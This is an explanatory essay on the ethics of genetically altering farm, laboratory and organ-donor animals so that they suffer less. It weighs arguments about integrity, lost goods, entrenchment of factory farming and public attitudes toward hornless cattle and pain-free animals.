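Suppose a life's value is its welfare plus a bonus for being intact. With a bonus of 3, an intact hen whose welfare is −1 scores 2, while an altered hen whose welfare is +1 scores 1. A smaller bonus has the same problem. With a bonus of 0.5, an intact hen at −0.1 scores 0.4 and an altered hen at +0.1 scores 0.1. Any fixed bonus, however small, will rank some intact hen with negative welfare above some altered hen with positive welfare.

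The bonus doesn't have to be fixed, however. A defender could count it only when both lives are worth living, or only to break a tie. One of the paper's reviewers suggested the tiebreaker, and Shriver and McConnachie reply that neither Gavrell Ortiz nor Bovenkerk and colleagues limit their concepts in this way. That reply works against those writers, but not against someone who accepts the limit. Such a person would object to disenhancing contented hens on a good farm, but not to disenhancing the hens with the worst lives, which the proposals are mostly about.

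The argument also applies to many goods besides integrity. If friendship is good for someone beyond the pleasure it brings, we can describe a similar pair of lives, in which the friendless person is happier and the person with friends has slightly more suffering than pleasure. Few people would conclude from this that friendship has no value of its own. A hedonist would, but the argument was supposed to persuade people who aren't already hedonists.

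### Goods that leave the animal cold

Shriver and McConnachie's better reply uses the resonance constraint, a principle from the philosophy of human well-being that says nothing can be good for someone unless it connects in some way with what she would find attractive. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that any other view would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Shriver and McConnachie argue that integrity fails this test because a pig cares about rooting, company and whether her leg hurts, but not about being whole as such.

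Railton qualified this by saying that a good must attract the person "at least if he were rational and aware". A defender of dignity might therefore claim that a fully rational pig would value her dignity. Shriver and McConnachie reply that this would make the constraint meaningless. A woman who looks back and wishes she had pursued music at twenty is correcting her younger self by her own standards, but a pig who cared about dignity would need concepts that no pig has. If such concepts counted, ideas completely alien to human beings could equally determine what is good for us.

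This is a strong objection to the claim that a pig is harmed by losing her integrity. It doesn't count against the separate claim that people act wrongly when they remove it. Bovenkerk's emphasis on intention and Abbate's on respect both concern how people behave, and someone can behave badly without making anyone's life worse. But then the objection to the engineering is no longer that the animal loses something.

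Shriver and McConnachie also draw a stronger conclusion than Railton's test supports. They conclude that what is good for a farm animal can't differ from her welfare, by which they mean her subjective experience. But an animal can care about things outside her own experience. A cow who searches for her missing calf seems to want the calf, not just relief from distress. If so, getting the calf back may be good for her in a way that a pill to stop the distress would not be, and it would still pass Railton's test. The test rules out only things to which the animal is completely indifferent, not everything except pleasure. Railton was writing about people, and whether his test protects them more than it protects pigs is a separate question.

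### Misjudging life with a disability

People tend to overestimate how bad it would be to lack a capacity they have always had. Shriver and McConnachie cite a 1996 review by Diener and Diener, *Most People Are Happy*, in which blind people, people with severe spinal injuries and people with quadriplegia reported significant levels of happiness. Disabled people often rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect, which researchers call "the disability paradox". One likely reason is that outsiders imagine how they would feel just after losing the capacity.

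They may also confuse an activity with what makes it worthwhile. Campbell and Stramondo, whom Shriver and McConnachie quote, point out that the same activity can be good because it is enjoyable, strengthens a relationship or is an achievement, and that most disabilities rule out only some ways of getting these benefits. A blind person can't watch a film in the usual way but can enjoy a concert with the same friends.

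Shriver and McConnachie admit that not all of this applies to animals. A hen doesn't suffer from social stigma, and she can't value blindness for freeing her from other people's ideas of what is normal. They conclude only that nobody should assume an altered animal is worse off. That is sound advice, but the disability research doesn't justify discounting the problems experiments have found in blind chickens.

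Hens also have fewer alternatives than people do. A blind person can use a cane, read braille or ask for directions, while a hen in a bare cage had little to do even when she could see. Happiness surveys can't settle whether anything besides happiness matters, so Gavrell Ortiz could accept that a blind hen is perfectly content and still think the breeder had a reason not to blind her.

Having other routes to the same good things matters most when the change is to what an animal can feel. Blindness closes one route to many good things but usually leaves others open. Monsó and Hintze argue, roughly, that if several good things all depend on being able to feel bad, removing that ability would close every route to them.

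### A pig without bad feelings

Monsó and Hintze imagine a pig called Wilbur. They use a model that places every feeling on two scales, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to intense. Wilbur was engineered as an embryo to have no capacity for feelings on the unpleasant side. Monsó and Hintze specify that the same embryo would otherwise have grown into an ordinary pig. This avoids the non-identity problem, so it makes sense to ask what the change took from him.

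Monsó and Hintze also assume that the technology works better than it probably would, so that Wilbur still has sensory pain and still learns to avoid harmful things. They defend this as at least conceivable, because scientists still debate whether insects feel pain even though insects clearly detect harm and learn from it. But the mice without P311 failed to avoid a place where they had been hurt, which is a reason to doubt that it would work in practice. If the assumption is wrong, Wilbur is in more danger and the case against creating him is stronger. A pig that keeps putting weight on a bad joint may damage it permanently, and then he can't run about even if he has a field.

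### Caring for others

The best evidence that Wilbur would lose something concerns his ability to care about other pigs. Monsó and Hintze cite an experiment in which rats given an anti-anxiety drug were far less likely to free a trapped rat. The drugged rats still opened a restrainer to get chocolate, so they weren't just too sleepy to open it. The researchers concluded that rats help because they share the trapped rat's distress. In another experiment, a drug that blocks the hormone oxytocin stopped prairie voles from consoling a companion that had received a painful treatment. In a third experiment, rats were more likely to help another rat in an unpleasant situation if they had been through it themselves.

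The evidence from farm animals is thinner, as Monsó and Hintze say. Several studies suggest that farm animals can catch each other's emotions. In one study, calves preferred to spend time with calves that had undergone an unpleasant procedure, and in another, horses intervened in fights and consoled the victim. Neither study tested whether the animals had to feel distress themselves to respond this way. The vole experiment is weaker support than the one with trapped rats, because oxytocin does more than spread distress.

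Still, we can reasonably expect Wilbur to help less. How much this matters depends on whether the other pigs can suffer. If none can, none needs consoling, and a hedonist will see little loss. But they could still need help when they get stuck, fall ill or go hungry. A sow who isn't upset by the squeals of a piglet she is lying on might be slower to get off it. Monsó and Hintze also say that caring is good in itself, because being caring is a praiseworthy trait. The rat experiments can't test that moral claim.

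### Contrast and absorption

Even a hedonist should worry if being unable to suffer would weaken Wilbur's pleasures. Monsó and Hintze suggest that an animal must sometimes feel bad to feel good fully. They draw on the psychologist Richard Solomon's theory that each emotion triggers an opposite one, so that relief or pleasure follows distress. They also acknowledge a rival theory that positive and negative feelings are independent, which they say would reduce their concern.

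Human cases fit the rival theory better, since people born unable to feel pain enjoy themselves normally. Shriver and McConnachie grant only that people may appreciate some pleasures more if they know what it is like to go without. Jo Cameron also seems to enjoy her life, and Devolder and Eggel took her two genetic differences to suggest that an edit could reduce pain without reducing positive experience. Even if those differences don't explain her condition, she feels little pain and has plenty of positive experience. She is an imperfect comparison for Wilbur, because she still cries at sad films, and he couldn't feel sadness.

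Monsó and Hintze also suggest that Wilbur could not experience "flow", the psychologists' term for the pleasure of being completely absorbed in a skilled activity, such as climbing or playing an instrument. Flow arises when a task is hard enough not to be boring but not so hard that it causes anxiety. A cow eating the grass in front of her doesn't experience it, because grazing is no challenge. Monsó and Hintze "speculate" that a task is only a challenge for someone who could be frustrated by it or afraid of failing.

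But a task can be difficult even if failing at it doesn't hurt. Wilbur might work at a puzzle feeder because he wants the food, and enjoy the puzzle more as he gets better at it. Researchers have only recently begun to discuss whether animals experience flow, so nobody knows whether he would lack anything that ordinary pigs have.

### Company, character and protest

The claims about the remaining losses rest mostly on argument. Monsó and Hintze say that Wilbur's friendships would be superficial. If he feels only good things around other pigs, one companion is as good as another. If no pig can feel betrayed by him, he can't be loyal to them. Pigs that never get angry would have no reason to reconcile, and no pig would grieve for another. They also doubt that a mother who feels nothing when she loses her young can really love them.

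By definition, Wilbur couldn't grieve, but his companions wouldn't have to be interchangeable to him. Pleasant feelings come in degrees, so he might enjoy one pig's company far more than another's and seek her out. He would not miss her when she was gone, which many people will think makes the bond shallower, though a hedonist will think it makes the bond better. Monsó and Hintze appeal to Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a thought experiment in which people can plug into a device that gives them nothing but pleasant experiences. Most people say they would refuse, partly because their relationships would not be real. Wilbur's relationships are with real pigs, so that reason for refusing doesn't apply to his life.

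Wilbur's individuality seems less important. One pig is scared of humans, another is grouchy when hungry, and a third is easily bored, and Monsó and Hintze argue that a herd without bad feelings would lose these differences. They point out that Wilbur would be more distinctive if he were the only altered pig. This is an odd kind of loss, because how much he loses depends on what engineers did to the other pigs. Altered pigs would also still differ in curiosity, playfulness and choice of friends. It is hard to see why a pig would care how varied the herd's temperaments are, so of the losses on the list, this one is the most likely to fail Railton's test.

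Wilbur would also have fewer reasons to act. Boredom makes animals explore, and frustration helps them learn what they need to do better. Welfare scientists recommend letting pigs root and giving zoo animals puzzle boxes because animals seem to benefit from working things out. Monsó and Hintze accept that Wilbur would keep some ability to do this, but say that an animal who was always content would have little reason to do anything. However, in their own evidence, the drugged rats that ignored a trapped companion still opened the restrainer for chocolate, which suggests that the prospect of something good can be reason enough.

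They connect this capacity to meaning, adopting an account on which an animal's life has meaning when she adds something good to the world through her own actions. A pig might gain meaning from comforting another pig, but a dairy cow doesn't gain it from the pleasure people take in her milk, since she didn't set out to produce it. If Wilbur acts and cares less, his life has less meaning, so the claim that he loses meaning is about as strong as the evidence on whether he cares less.

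The last good is political participation. Monsó and Hintze use the term to describe how animals already object to their treatment by refusing to cooperate, attacking their handlers, and escaping from farms and slaughterhouses. Of the goods they discuss, they think this is the one farm animals can exercise most today. They say Wilbur would be completely docile and unable to protest.

It is a stretch to call the ability to protest a good in its own right for a pig, since an animal that runs from a slaughterhouse is trying to get away, not to influence policy. But protest matters a great deal in practice, because a squealing or struggling pig alerts people that something is wrong. If Wilbur, who cannot suffer, ran out of water, he wouldn't find thirst unpleasant and might not make a fuss. He could still show preferences, such as by walking to the pen he likes better, but only if the farmer gave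 him a choice.

### Better off than now, worse off than he could be

Monsó and Hintze accept that altering farm animals might make some lives worth living that otherwise wouldn't be. Wilbur's losses are small on an intensive farm, because an ordinary pig there has little chance to make lasting friends or master anything difficult. But in better surroundings an ordinary pig could do these things, while Wilbur could do them only partly or not at all. Monsó and Hintze therefore think he is better off than pigs are now but worse off than he could have been.

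The second comparison is between Wilbur in a bare pen and an ordinary pig with space, company and things to do, so it changes both the pig and the farm. A fairer test of the alteration would put both pigs in the good surroundings. The ordinary pig would still sometimes suffer from illness, lost fights and fear on the way to slaughter, and Wilbur would not. If only pleasure and suffering count, Wilbur may well have the better life, unless contrast and flow matter more than the evidence suggests. Monsó and Hintze's argument depends on caring and close relationships being good for a pig apart from how they feel. That is plausible for an animal as social as a pig, but they don't say how much suffering is worth accepting for these goods.

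Their argument also applies less well to milder changes. They chose a pig with no unpleasant feelings to show that a good life requires such feelings, and they set aside changes that would only make those feelings weaker or less varied. A pig altered as Shriver proposed could still miss a companion and be upset by another pig's distress, so she would keep most of what Wilbur loses. But she would still suffer from boredom and loneliness in a bare pen.

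## Is it wrong to change the animal when the conditions could be changed?

Most of the companies that would pay to alter farm animals also decide how those animals live. Critics therefore object that disenhancement treats crowded barns and bare pens as if nobody had chosen them. This objection is fair against a company that could afford better barns. It is weaker against a researcher who has no say over the barns, and it doesn't show that altered animals would be worse off than animals on farms today. Critics also predict that relieving the suffering will keep bad farms going. They may be right, but there is little evidence either way.

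### Solid walls for cattle

*Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* (Murphy and Kabasenche, 2018) uses Temple Grandin's work on slaughterhouses as an example of changing the surroundings instead of the animal. Cattle have wide-angle vision and panic when they see the cattle ahead of them being slaughtered. Grandin recommended curved chutes with solid walls to block the view. Someone using disenhancement would instead try to narrow the animal's field of vision.

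The chute's wall blocks a frightening view for a few minutes without altering the animal's eyes. It is also easier to correct, because a builder can move a wall, while a breeder who discovers a harmful side effect has to replace the herd. To design the chute, Grandin first had to work out what was frightening the cattle. Murphy and Kabasenche think this matters morally because it responds to what an animal needs, while disenhancement removes the need.

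Changing the surroundings can also solve more of the problem than changing the animal. Crowded pigs bite each other's tails. Breeding pigs without tails would prevent those bites but leave the urge to bite, whereas more space and something to root in and chew would help with both. A bare pen frustrates several needs, and a breeder would have to find and remove each one separately.

But Grandin's curved chute still leads to slaughter, and Murphy and Kabasenche acknowledge that abolitionists, who want to end animal farming altogether, often object to reforms like hers because they make slaughter seem normal. If improving a system is wrong whenever it makes the system easier to accept, the objection applies to better buildings as well as altered animals.

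### What is disenhancement for?

The philosopher Adam Henschke argued in 2012 that we can't judge disenhancement until we know why anyone would do it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in which Jack drives hundreds of kilometres to Chicago, where he visits his mother and buys paperclips. Only the visit explains such a long drive. Similarly, a meat company might say that it wants to reduce suffering, but Henschke thinks the desire to sell or earn more while attracting less criticism explains its behaviour. Schultz-Bergin's *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* sets out this argument before criticising it.

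Henschke concludes that disenhancement is not morally or practically justified. On this view, reducing suffering doesn't count in its favour, because there are better ways to reduce suffering, such as ending industrial farming or paying for a clean-water project.

Schultz-Bergin accepts, for the sake of argument, that the company wants profit and less criticism, but denies that everyone working on the project must want the same. An employer limits what a scientist can work on but doesn't determine why she chooses one project over another. Someone who cares about hens might join an egg company because she can do more for them there than anywhere else. Grandin has worked with the meat industry for years and tells it that welfare reforms can raise productivity, but presumably that isn't why she does the work.

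This reply seems right, and it also answers the point about clean water. A scientist whose employer will pay for research on hens can't spend that money on wells, so it could be reasonable for her to do the research. But her employer could pay for better housing, and Schultz-Bergin's reply doesn't excuse it for refusing.

Arianna Ferrari, who also wrote in 2012 and opposes all exploitation of animals, doubts that this is a real philosophical puzzle. Ferrari thinks improving an animal's welfare conflicts with preserving its capacities only because people deny animals basic rights and make their existence depend on being used. This explains well where the choice comes from. But billions of animals are already in that position, and someone who can't free them still has to decide whether making them suffer less would be an improvement.

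### The logic of domination

Murphy and Kabasenche instead draw on ecofeminism, which studies links between the oppression of women and of animals. They use the philosopher Karen Warren's account of the "logic of domination", in which people rank some beings above others, split the world into opposed pairs such as mind and body, and value one side of each pair more. People then assume that those who rank higher may subordinate those who rank lower. Murphy and Kabasenche see the same pattern in farming. For example, the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out farm animals, and people value animals according to whether they want them as pets, research subjects or food.

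They compare disenhancement to "benevolent sexism". A man who always pays the bill may mean well, but the habit looks worse in a society that expects women to depend on men for money. Likewise, disenhancing a hen may be kind to her but help keep her in a system that shouldn't exist. They begin with the history of lobotomy, but their argument about farms doesn't depend on it.

This is a strong argument against treating disenhancement as a favour that settles what people owe to farm animals. It is a weaker argument that the hen would be better off unaltered, because an unaltered hen in the same cage is under just as much human control and suffers more. The sexism example differs here, because a woman whose date pays for dinner could have paid for it herself.

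Murphy and Kabasenche make a more specific objection, that a meaningful relationship between farmers and their animals could be lost. They cite a study in which cows gave more milk when the people looking after them had more empathy and were happier in their work, and they worry that farmers will care less about animals that are less aware. But the study found only a correlation, and easy, productive cows may make people like their work more. A microcephalic lump couldn't have a relationship with a farmer, but a hornless cow could, and the relationship would presumably benefit if the farmer never had to burn off her horns when she was a calf. Farmers who keep tens of thousands of chickens in a shed have hardly any relationship with them to protect.

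They also argue that the reasoning has no natural stopping point. If experienced suffering is the basic problem, engineers should keep going until the animal can't experience anything. If the basic problem is oppression, disenhancement doesn't address it, or makes it worse by encouraging complacency.

Neither half of this dilemma is decisive. Someone who cares about suffering usually cares about pleasure too, so they have a reason to stop changing the animal before it loses more in pleasure than it gains in relief. A measure can also be worthwhile without solving the basic problem, just as a painkiller still helps a prisoner who was unjustly convicted.

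The better reason to expect escalation is that mild changes may fail without anyone noticing. Murphy and Kabasenche mention the possibility of "stoic" animals, which look calm but still feel pain, frustration or anxiety. An engineer who wanted to be sure that an animal didn't suffer might prefer one with no mind. This worry applies to changes meant to remove a feeling, but not to hornless cattle, because anyone can see that a calf without horns doesn't need dehorning.

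### Pride, coldness and mixed motives

In *The opposite of human enhancement* (2008), Thompson tentatively suggested that people who would disenhance animals might be proud, cold or greedy. Clare Palmer objected that their motives could be good, and that the criticism seems to apply too broadly. Anyone who makes it must either accept that ordinary selective breeding shows the same vices or explain why disenhancement is worse.

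Murphy and Kabasenche try to explain it through the industry's motives. They think a wish to help animals "only if we can do so without sacrificing production and efficiency" isn't purely altruistic. They ask only that the motive be reasonably consistent, since pure altruism would be too high a standard for most human activity. Someone who cares enough about hens to edit their genes should also make whatever cheaper improvements are available. They think the industry fails this test, because it could do much more for animals than it does.

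This approach avoids the non-identity problem, because a breeder can act from a bad motive even if no hen is worse off. Consistency is a sensible test of motive because outsiders can check it. If a company pays for research into painless pigs but refuses to give its pigs straw, that shows fairly clearly that their welfare isn't its main concern.

However, the test doesn't condemn disenhancement itself. A farmer who had already made every affordable improvement would pass it. So would Shriver, who supports altering the animals because he doesn't expect people to give up factory-farmed meat. And if a company bred hens that really did suffer less, any benefit to the hens would be the same whether the company acted out of greed or compassion.

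Schultz-Bergin suggests a better explanation of the discomfort, using Elizabeth Anderson's theory that there are different ways to value things. On her view, people should respect some things, and treating them as commodities is a mistake even when nobody gets hurt. Disenhancement may trouble people because it takes the commodity view of animals to its limit by redesigning the animal to fit the production line. But the industry already views animals as commodities, so disenhancement makes a general problem easier to see. The explanation doesn't show that ordinary hens on the same farm receive more respect than disenhanced ones.

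### Better than which alternative?

Most people in this dispute agree that altering the animals, if it worked, would be better than leaving today's farms as they are. They disagree mainly about what to compare the change with. Monsó and Hintze call disenhancement "defeatist" because it takes the barren conditions as given, and they say it is preferable only if the status quo is the only alternative.

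Shriver and McConnachie concede much of this. They say gene editing has a serious disadvantage compared with plant-based food or cultivated meat, and might look like the least attractive option. A large shift to plants would use less land, emit less greenhouse gas and spare billions of animals, whereas disenhanced animals would still need feed and produce manure. Gene editing could help a little with pollution, since researchers have made pigs that excrete 75% less phosphorus, but their development stopped.

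Shriver and McConnachie still want the research to continue, for two main reasons. Nobody knows whether cultivated meat will succeed or how many people will switch to plants. And laboratories are going to edit livestock anyway for productivity and human health, so somebody should make sure they consider the animals' welfare too. The second reason is good, but it is a better argument for having welfare advocates in the laboratory than for any particular alteration.

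They are too quick to dismiss better farming. In a footnote, they say that letting animals graze freely for most of their lives is probably not an option worldwide if population and demand for meat keep growing. That may be true, but there are many options between a bare crate and open pasture. A pig in an indoor pen with more space, straw and company would need far less land than one on pasture, and would still be much better off than one in a crate.

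How much better alternatives matter depends on how likely they are and whether altering animals hinders them. Suppose that altering hens would certainly remove 30% of their suffering, while a campaign for better barns would remove 80% if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If a donor could fund only one, the campaign would be the better choice if its chance of success was above 37.5%, since 0.375 × 80 = 30. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The donor wouldn't have to choose if they could fund both and neither harmed the other. Monsó and Hintze think researchers should spend their limited time and money on better environments, which is a reasonable priority even for someone who sees nothing wrong with altering animals.

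Schultz-Bergin connects the dispute to the distinction in political philosophy between ideal theory, which concerns how we would arrange institutions if we could create them by decree, and non-ideal theory, which concerns what to do given existing injustices, people's biases and the difficulty of moving to something better. Singer's and Regan's theories are mostly about how individuals should act in the world as it is, so they favor disenhancement when the alternative is current farms. When people judge disenhancement intuitively, they may instead be comparing it with a world that has no such farms. If so, the theories and the intuitions concern different questions, and Thompson's conundrum largely disappears.

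This probably explains part of the common reaction. Researchers could test it by telling people that the farm can't improve and asking whether they still object. If they do, they must be objecting to something besides the missed chance of reform. Bovenkerk has since argued that the debate needs both kinds of theory, which seems right. We need an ideal to judge whether a change leads toward something worthwhile, but an ideal alone does little for a hen whose farm won't change this year.

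### Does relief keep bad farms going?

Non-ideal theory has to consider what happens next, and the main worry is that less suffering per animal will make bad farms more acceptable or more profitable. A simple formula shows how large this effect would have to be:

$$T = N \times h \times s$$

Here *T* is total suffering, *N* is the number of animals, *h* is the hardship each one faces, and *s* is how much each one suffers from a given amount of hardship. If an alteration halves *s*, *T* falls only if *N* × *h* less than doubles.

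Suppose a farmer responds to the altered hens by keeping 30% more of them, and the crowding makes each hen's conditions 50% harsher. Then *N* × *h* becomes 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95 times what it was, and total suffering falls by only 2.5%. If conditions become 60% harsher instead, total suffering rises by 4%.

The size of the alteration makes a big difference:

| Sensitivity after the change | Rise in *N* × *h* that cancels the benefit |
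|---|---|
| 90% of normal | 11% |
| 50% of normal | 100% |
| 10% of normal | 900% |

A small reduction in sensitivity is easier to cancel than a very large one, so the objection is strongest against modest changes, which people tend to find least disturbing.

The formula overstates the benefit of reducing sensitivity, because an animal has more than one kind. If half of a hen's suffering is pain and half is frustration, halving her sensitivity to pain removes only a quarter of the total. A rise of one third in *N* × *h* would then cancel the benefit. The extra crowding would also probably add more frustration than pain, and the alteration does not reduce frustration.

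A similar calculation applies to delay. Suppose that reform would end the suffering in 20 years if the animals were left unaltered. If altering them halved their suffering immediately but delayed reform, the total would still be lower as long as the delay was less than 20 years. This is a reason not to treat every delay as a decisive objection to altering the animals.

The usual precedent is antibiotics. Shriver and McConnachie acknowledge that heavy use of antibiotics made some diseases less likely but presumably also let farmers confine animals more intensively, and that genetic resistance to disease could do the same. They think this unlikely because many companies have recently promised to move away from the worst confinement, and some have committed their suppliers to slower-growing chickens, which are better off but less productive. They also doubt that the public would easily stop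 caring after hearing these promises.

That reply is only partly convincing, because promised barns may not get built, and the people pressing for them might stop if they came to believe that altered animals didn't suffer. Monsó and Hintze likewise expect that disenhancement would make intensive farming more acceptable to the public. Shriver and McConnachie also reply that it could have the opposite effect, because getting the public to think about welfare might lead to further reforms. They consider such predictions too speculative to justify rejecting a concrete improvement.

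Antibiotics are also a better precedent for some alterations than for others. Disease kills animals and costs farmers money, which limits how tightly they can pack a barn. Antibiotics loosened that limit, and disease resistance or hens that don't peck each other could loosen it too. But farmers lose little money when animals mind pain, unless it slows growth or spoils the meat, so engineering animals not to mind it would mainly weaken the pressure from customers, campaigners and voters for better conditions.

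Friends of the Earth's campaign document *Engineering Harm* (2026) calls engineered livestock a "false solution" that entrenches factory farming by redesigning animals to endure it. Its main examples, cattle with thinner coats that tolerate heat better and pigs resistant to a serious respiratory disease, fit the antibiotics precedent fairly well. A third animal, a pig without a protein associated with allergic reactions to pork, doesn't fit, because the edit is for people with allergies and doesn't help pigs survive in crowded barns. None of the three animals was altered to feel less pain.

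The document doesn't show that farms have become harsher because of these animals, and such evidence could hardly exist yet. When the document was published, the resistant pigs weren't on the market, and it was unclear whether anyone was selling products from the cattle. It does show that developing such animals has drawbacks, which should count in any overall judgment. Only 90 of 435 piglets in the disease-resistance project carried the intended edit, and the developers discarded many animals with genetic abnormalities.

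Issues in Science and Technology's *Super-Muscly Pigs* raises the related concern that editing pigs to be more productive could lead farmers in countries with weak welfare laws to breed and slaughter more animals inhumanely. But if people eat the same amount of pork, more meat from each pig means fewer pigs. Whether the number of pigs rises depends on how much more pork people buy when it gets cheaper.

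### Laboratory animals

The objection assumes that the conditions could be changed, which is less clearly true in a laboratory, where the experiment itself may hurt the animal. European laboratories use about 12 million animals a year, a number that has stayed roughly constant for a decade. Devolder and Eggel propose editing most research animals to suffer less, and compare this to giving methadone to drug addicts. Ideally nobody would be addicted, but methadone reduces the harm in the meantime and doesn't stop anyone from fighting addiction.

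They think entrenchment is less likely in laboratories than on farms, because EU law sets the eventual goal of ending animal experiments and there is no such law for factory farming. This is somewhat reassuring, but the numbers have stayed flat, so the goal doesn't seem to have had much effect so far.

Their proposal may also expand the practice in a new way. Researchers in the EU must show that the expected benefits of an experiment outweigh the harm to the animals. Altered animals would make this easier, so a project might be approved for the knowledge it would bring, without a promise of practical benefits. Devolder and Eggel count this as an advantage. But some projects that would fail the test with ordinary mice would pass with altered ones, so the number of animals could rise, as in the formula. A regulator could prevent this by assessing each project as if the animals were unaltered,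 though that would give up the advantage.

Devolder and Eggel think even a long delay wouldn't necessarily make disenhancement wrong. They argue that it was right to improve the lives of enslaved people in America even if this delayed abolition, provided that the improvement was significant and there was no clear evidence of a significant delay. The analogy supports improving animals' lives in general, but it fits disenhancement less well, because better food or shorter hours didn't reduce enslaved people's ability to object to slavery.

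Pain that people can switch on and off is better suited to laboratories than to farms, because an experimenter, unlike a farmer, usually knows in advance when an animal will be hurt. Shriver and McConnachie describe work towards mice that would feel pain normally until researchers gave them a compound to turn it off. Researchers could then use the compound only for operations, though they would still need to check that it didn't spoil their results. Devolder and Eggel also say it would be a strong argument against the proposal if people handled altered animals so carelessly that the animals ended up worse off than ordinary ones.

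### Pigs raised as organ donors

Donor pigs are the clearest case in which some of the conditions can't easily change. More than 100,000 people in the US are waiting for an organ, and over a dozen of them die each day. Surgeons have begun transplanting hearts and kidneys from genetically engineered pigs into people. To avoid passing on infections, the pigs have to live indoors in pathogen-free facilities, and breeders separate piglets from their mothers after the first week. The pigs also undergo repeated blood tests and biopsies.

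*Genetic Disenhancement and Xenotransplantation* (Rodger, Hurst and colleagues, 2024) proposes genetically altering pigs raised for organ transplants so that they suffer less, but only if nothing else can remove the suffering and the organs stay healthy. Better housing would come first, and at least one facility reportedly gives its pigs company, toys, treats and room to walk about. The long-term painkillers and sedatives that Moen and Devolder suggest for farm animals might damage the kidneys, which are among the organs patients need.

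This order of priorities answers much of the objection. Under it, researchers should improve the surroundings as far as hygiene allows, then try drugs where those are safe, and alter the pig last. Rodger and colleagues themselves call this general line of reasoning "the defeatist argument", while Monsó and Hintze use "defeatist" as a criticism.

One change they suggest shows how hard the last step could be. They propose moderating a hormone that affects both the pig's production of cortisol, a stress hormone, and how she displays stress. That might make her calmer, or it might produce one of the stoic animals that Murphy and Kabasenche worry about, with low cortisol and quiet behaviour but the same distress. Cortisol and behaviour, the two most obvious signs of distress, would no longer be reliable.

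The case for altering donor pigs may also be weaker than the case for altering farm pigs, because donor pigs may already suffer less. *Ethical and legislative advances in xenotransplantation for clinical translation* suggests that they may receive better care than pigs on an ordinary commercial farm. Rodger and colleagues concede something similar.

Donor pigs have to be kept indoors for hygiene, but that doesn't show that donor pigs are necessary. *Xenotransplantation*, a critical paper on the practice, points out that ordinary animal research is supposed to be a step towards a treatment, whereas here the harmful use of pigs is the treatment's "end state". Engineering the pigs should therefore also be compared with getting organs from other sources. Rodger and colleagues doubt that human donation can meet the need, since only about 1% of people who die in the UK are eligible to donate, and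 even Spain's exceptionally successful system doesn't provide enough organs. They also support work on bioengineered organs.

Altering the pig also does not help the other animals that the programme uses. The Hastings Center's *Involuntary Donation* points out that research on these transplants has required hundreds of monkeys and other primates. They would continue to suffer unless researchers altered them too or stopped using them.

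## Where have the public and regulators drawn the line?

People are much more willing to accept cattle edited to grow no horns than chickens bred to be blind. Their acceptance also depends on what researchers tell them about the farm and on who they think will benefit. Regulators have cleared a few edited animals for food, but none was edited to suffer less from the same treatment. The main rules and proposals don't clearly distinguish removing a cause of harm from removing an animal's ability to mind it.

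### Pain-free laboratory animals

Renee Gardner and Alan Goldberg, the founding director of Johns Hopkins University's centre for alternatives to animal testing, surveyed about 250 people, including scientists and members of the animal welfare community, about laboratory animals engineered to feel no physical pain. Gardner described the results in the American Anti-Vivisection Society's *Ethics and Animals* (2009). Most respondents from every background said that nobody should create such an animal. Yet many, including most of those in animal protection, said that if one already existed, a scientist would be morally obliged to use it instead of an animal that could feel pain.

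*Pain-free animals could take suffering out of farming* (Callaway, 2009) reports that support was low even among researchers who experiment on animals. The Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute in Oxford, reports in its blog post *Anaesthe-steak™* that vegetarians and members of the animal protection community were "strongly opposed". Gardner gives no figures for each group, so it is hard to tell how much their views differed, and a sample of scientists and animal advocates doesn't represent the general public.

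Surprisingly, the people most concerned about animal suffering are the most opposed. Another blog post, *Behind the vail of (lots of) ignorance*, considers several explanations. Robert Wiblin suggested that vegetarians object to using animals as well as to hurting them, so they don't want to endorse a painless way of using them. He compared this to anaesthetising children so that they wouldn't feel abuse. Another explanation is that people who care more about animals have more worries, such as whether the animals would injure themselves, feel other kinds of distress or get rougher treatment. The least flattering explanation is that people who have made a sacrifice for a cause resent a solution that lets everyone else avoid making it, as some people might resent a machine that sorts the recycling for them.

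The last explanation fits the evidence badly. Advocates who wanted animals to go on feeling pain would be unlikely to say that scientists must use the painless animal once it exists. We would also expect them to dislike cultured meat, because it would spare everyone the effort of giving up meat. But in *Public attitudes toward the use of technology to create new types*, Ryan and Weary (2023) found that people who didn't eat meat gave cultured meat an average rating of 4.8, compared with 3.5 among meat-eaters, on a scale from 1 ("very wrong to do") to 7 ("very right to do").

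Wiblin's explanation fits both results, because cultured meat hardly uses animals, and the painless animal would replace one that scientists were going to use anyway. Worry about other harms probably matters too. Faunalytics' *Pain-Free Animals* accepted "humane meat" as an interim step towards ending animal farming but rejected engineered animals, partly because it was unclear whom to trust to measure an animal's pain.

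It's unclear whether vegetarians are more opposed in general. Ryan and Weary found no clear difference between meat-eaters' and other people's views of altered farm animals. But only 72 of the 747 people surveyed didn't eat meat, and each person judged only one of three technologies, so the survey could easily have missed a difference.

### Hornless cattle, blind chickens and animals without feelings

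*What do people think about genetic engineering?*, a review of questionnaire surveys, found that approval of food from engineered animals was very low in almost every country between 1987 and 2006. Support was higher for using the animals to make medicines or supply organs.

The public seems more accepting of hornless cattle. In *Public attitudes towards genetically modified polled cattle*, McConnachie, Hötzel and colleagues (2019) asked 434 Americans about adding the gene for hornlessness, which some breeds already have, to dairy cows. Respondents first read that farmers burn or cut out the tissue that grows horns, about 80% of the time without painkillers. Most had never heard of dehorning. About 66% called the modification a good thing and 23% a bad thing, and 66% said they would eat or drink the products. In explaining their answers, 72% mentioned animal welfare.

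The 957 Americans surveyed in Ritter, Shriver and colleagues (2019), *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle*, were less enthusiastic, giving hornless cattle an average of 3.7 out of 7. They were told much less about dehorning than McConnachie's respondents, which may explain the lower score. The samples also differed, because Ritter and colleagues weighted theirs to match the US population, while McConnachie's respondents were more educated, more liberal and more often male than the population.

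Ritter and colleagues tested whether the stated purpose of an edit changes people's answers. Each person read about hornless or disease-resistant cattle and was told that the purpose was animal welfare, lower costs, worker safety, or all three, or was given no purpose. For hornless cattle, people told the purpose was welfare scored the edit 0.86 points higher than those told it was to save money, and 0.95 points higher than those given no purpose. For disease resistance, the welfare group scored the edit one point higher than the cost group. Purpose does seem to matter, but the estimates are imprecise. The true difference for disease resistance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9 points.

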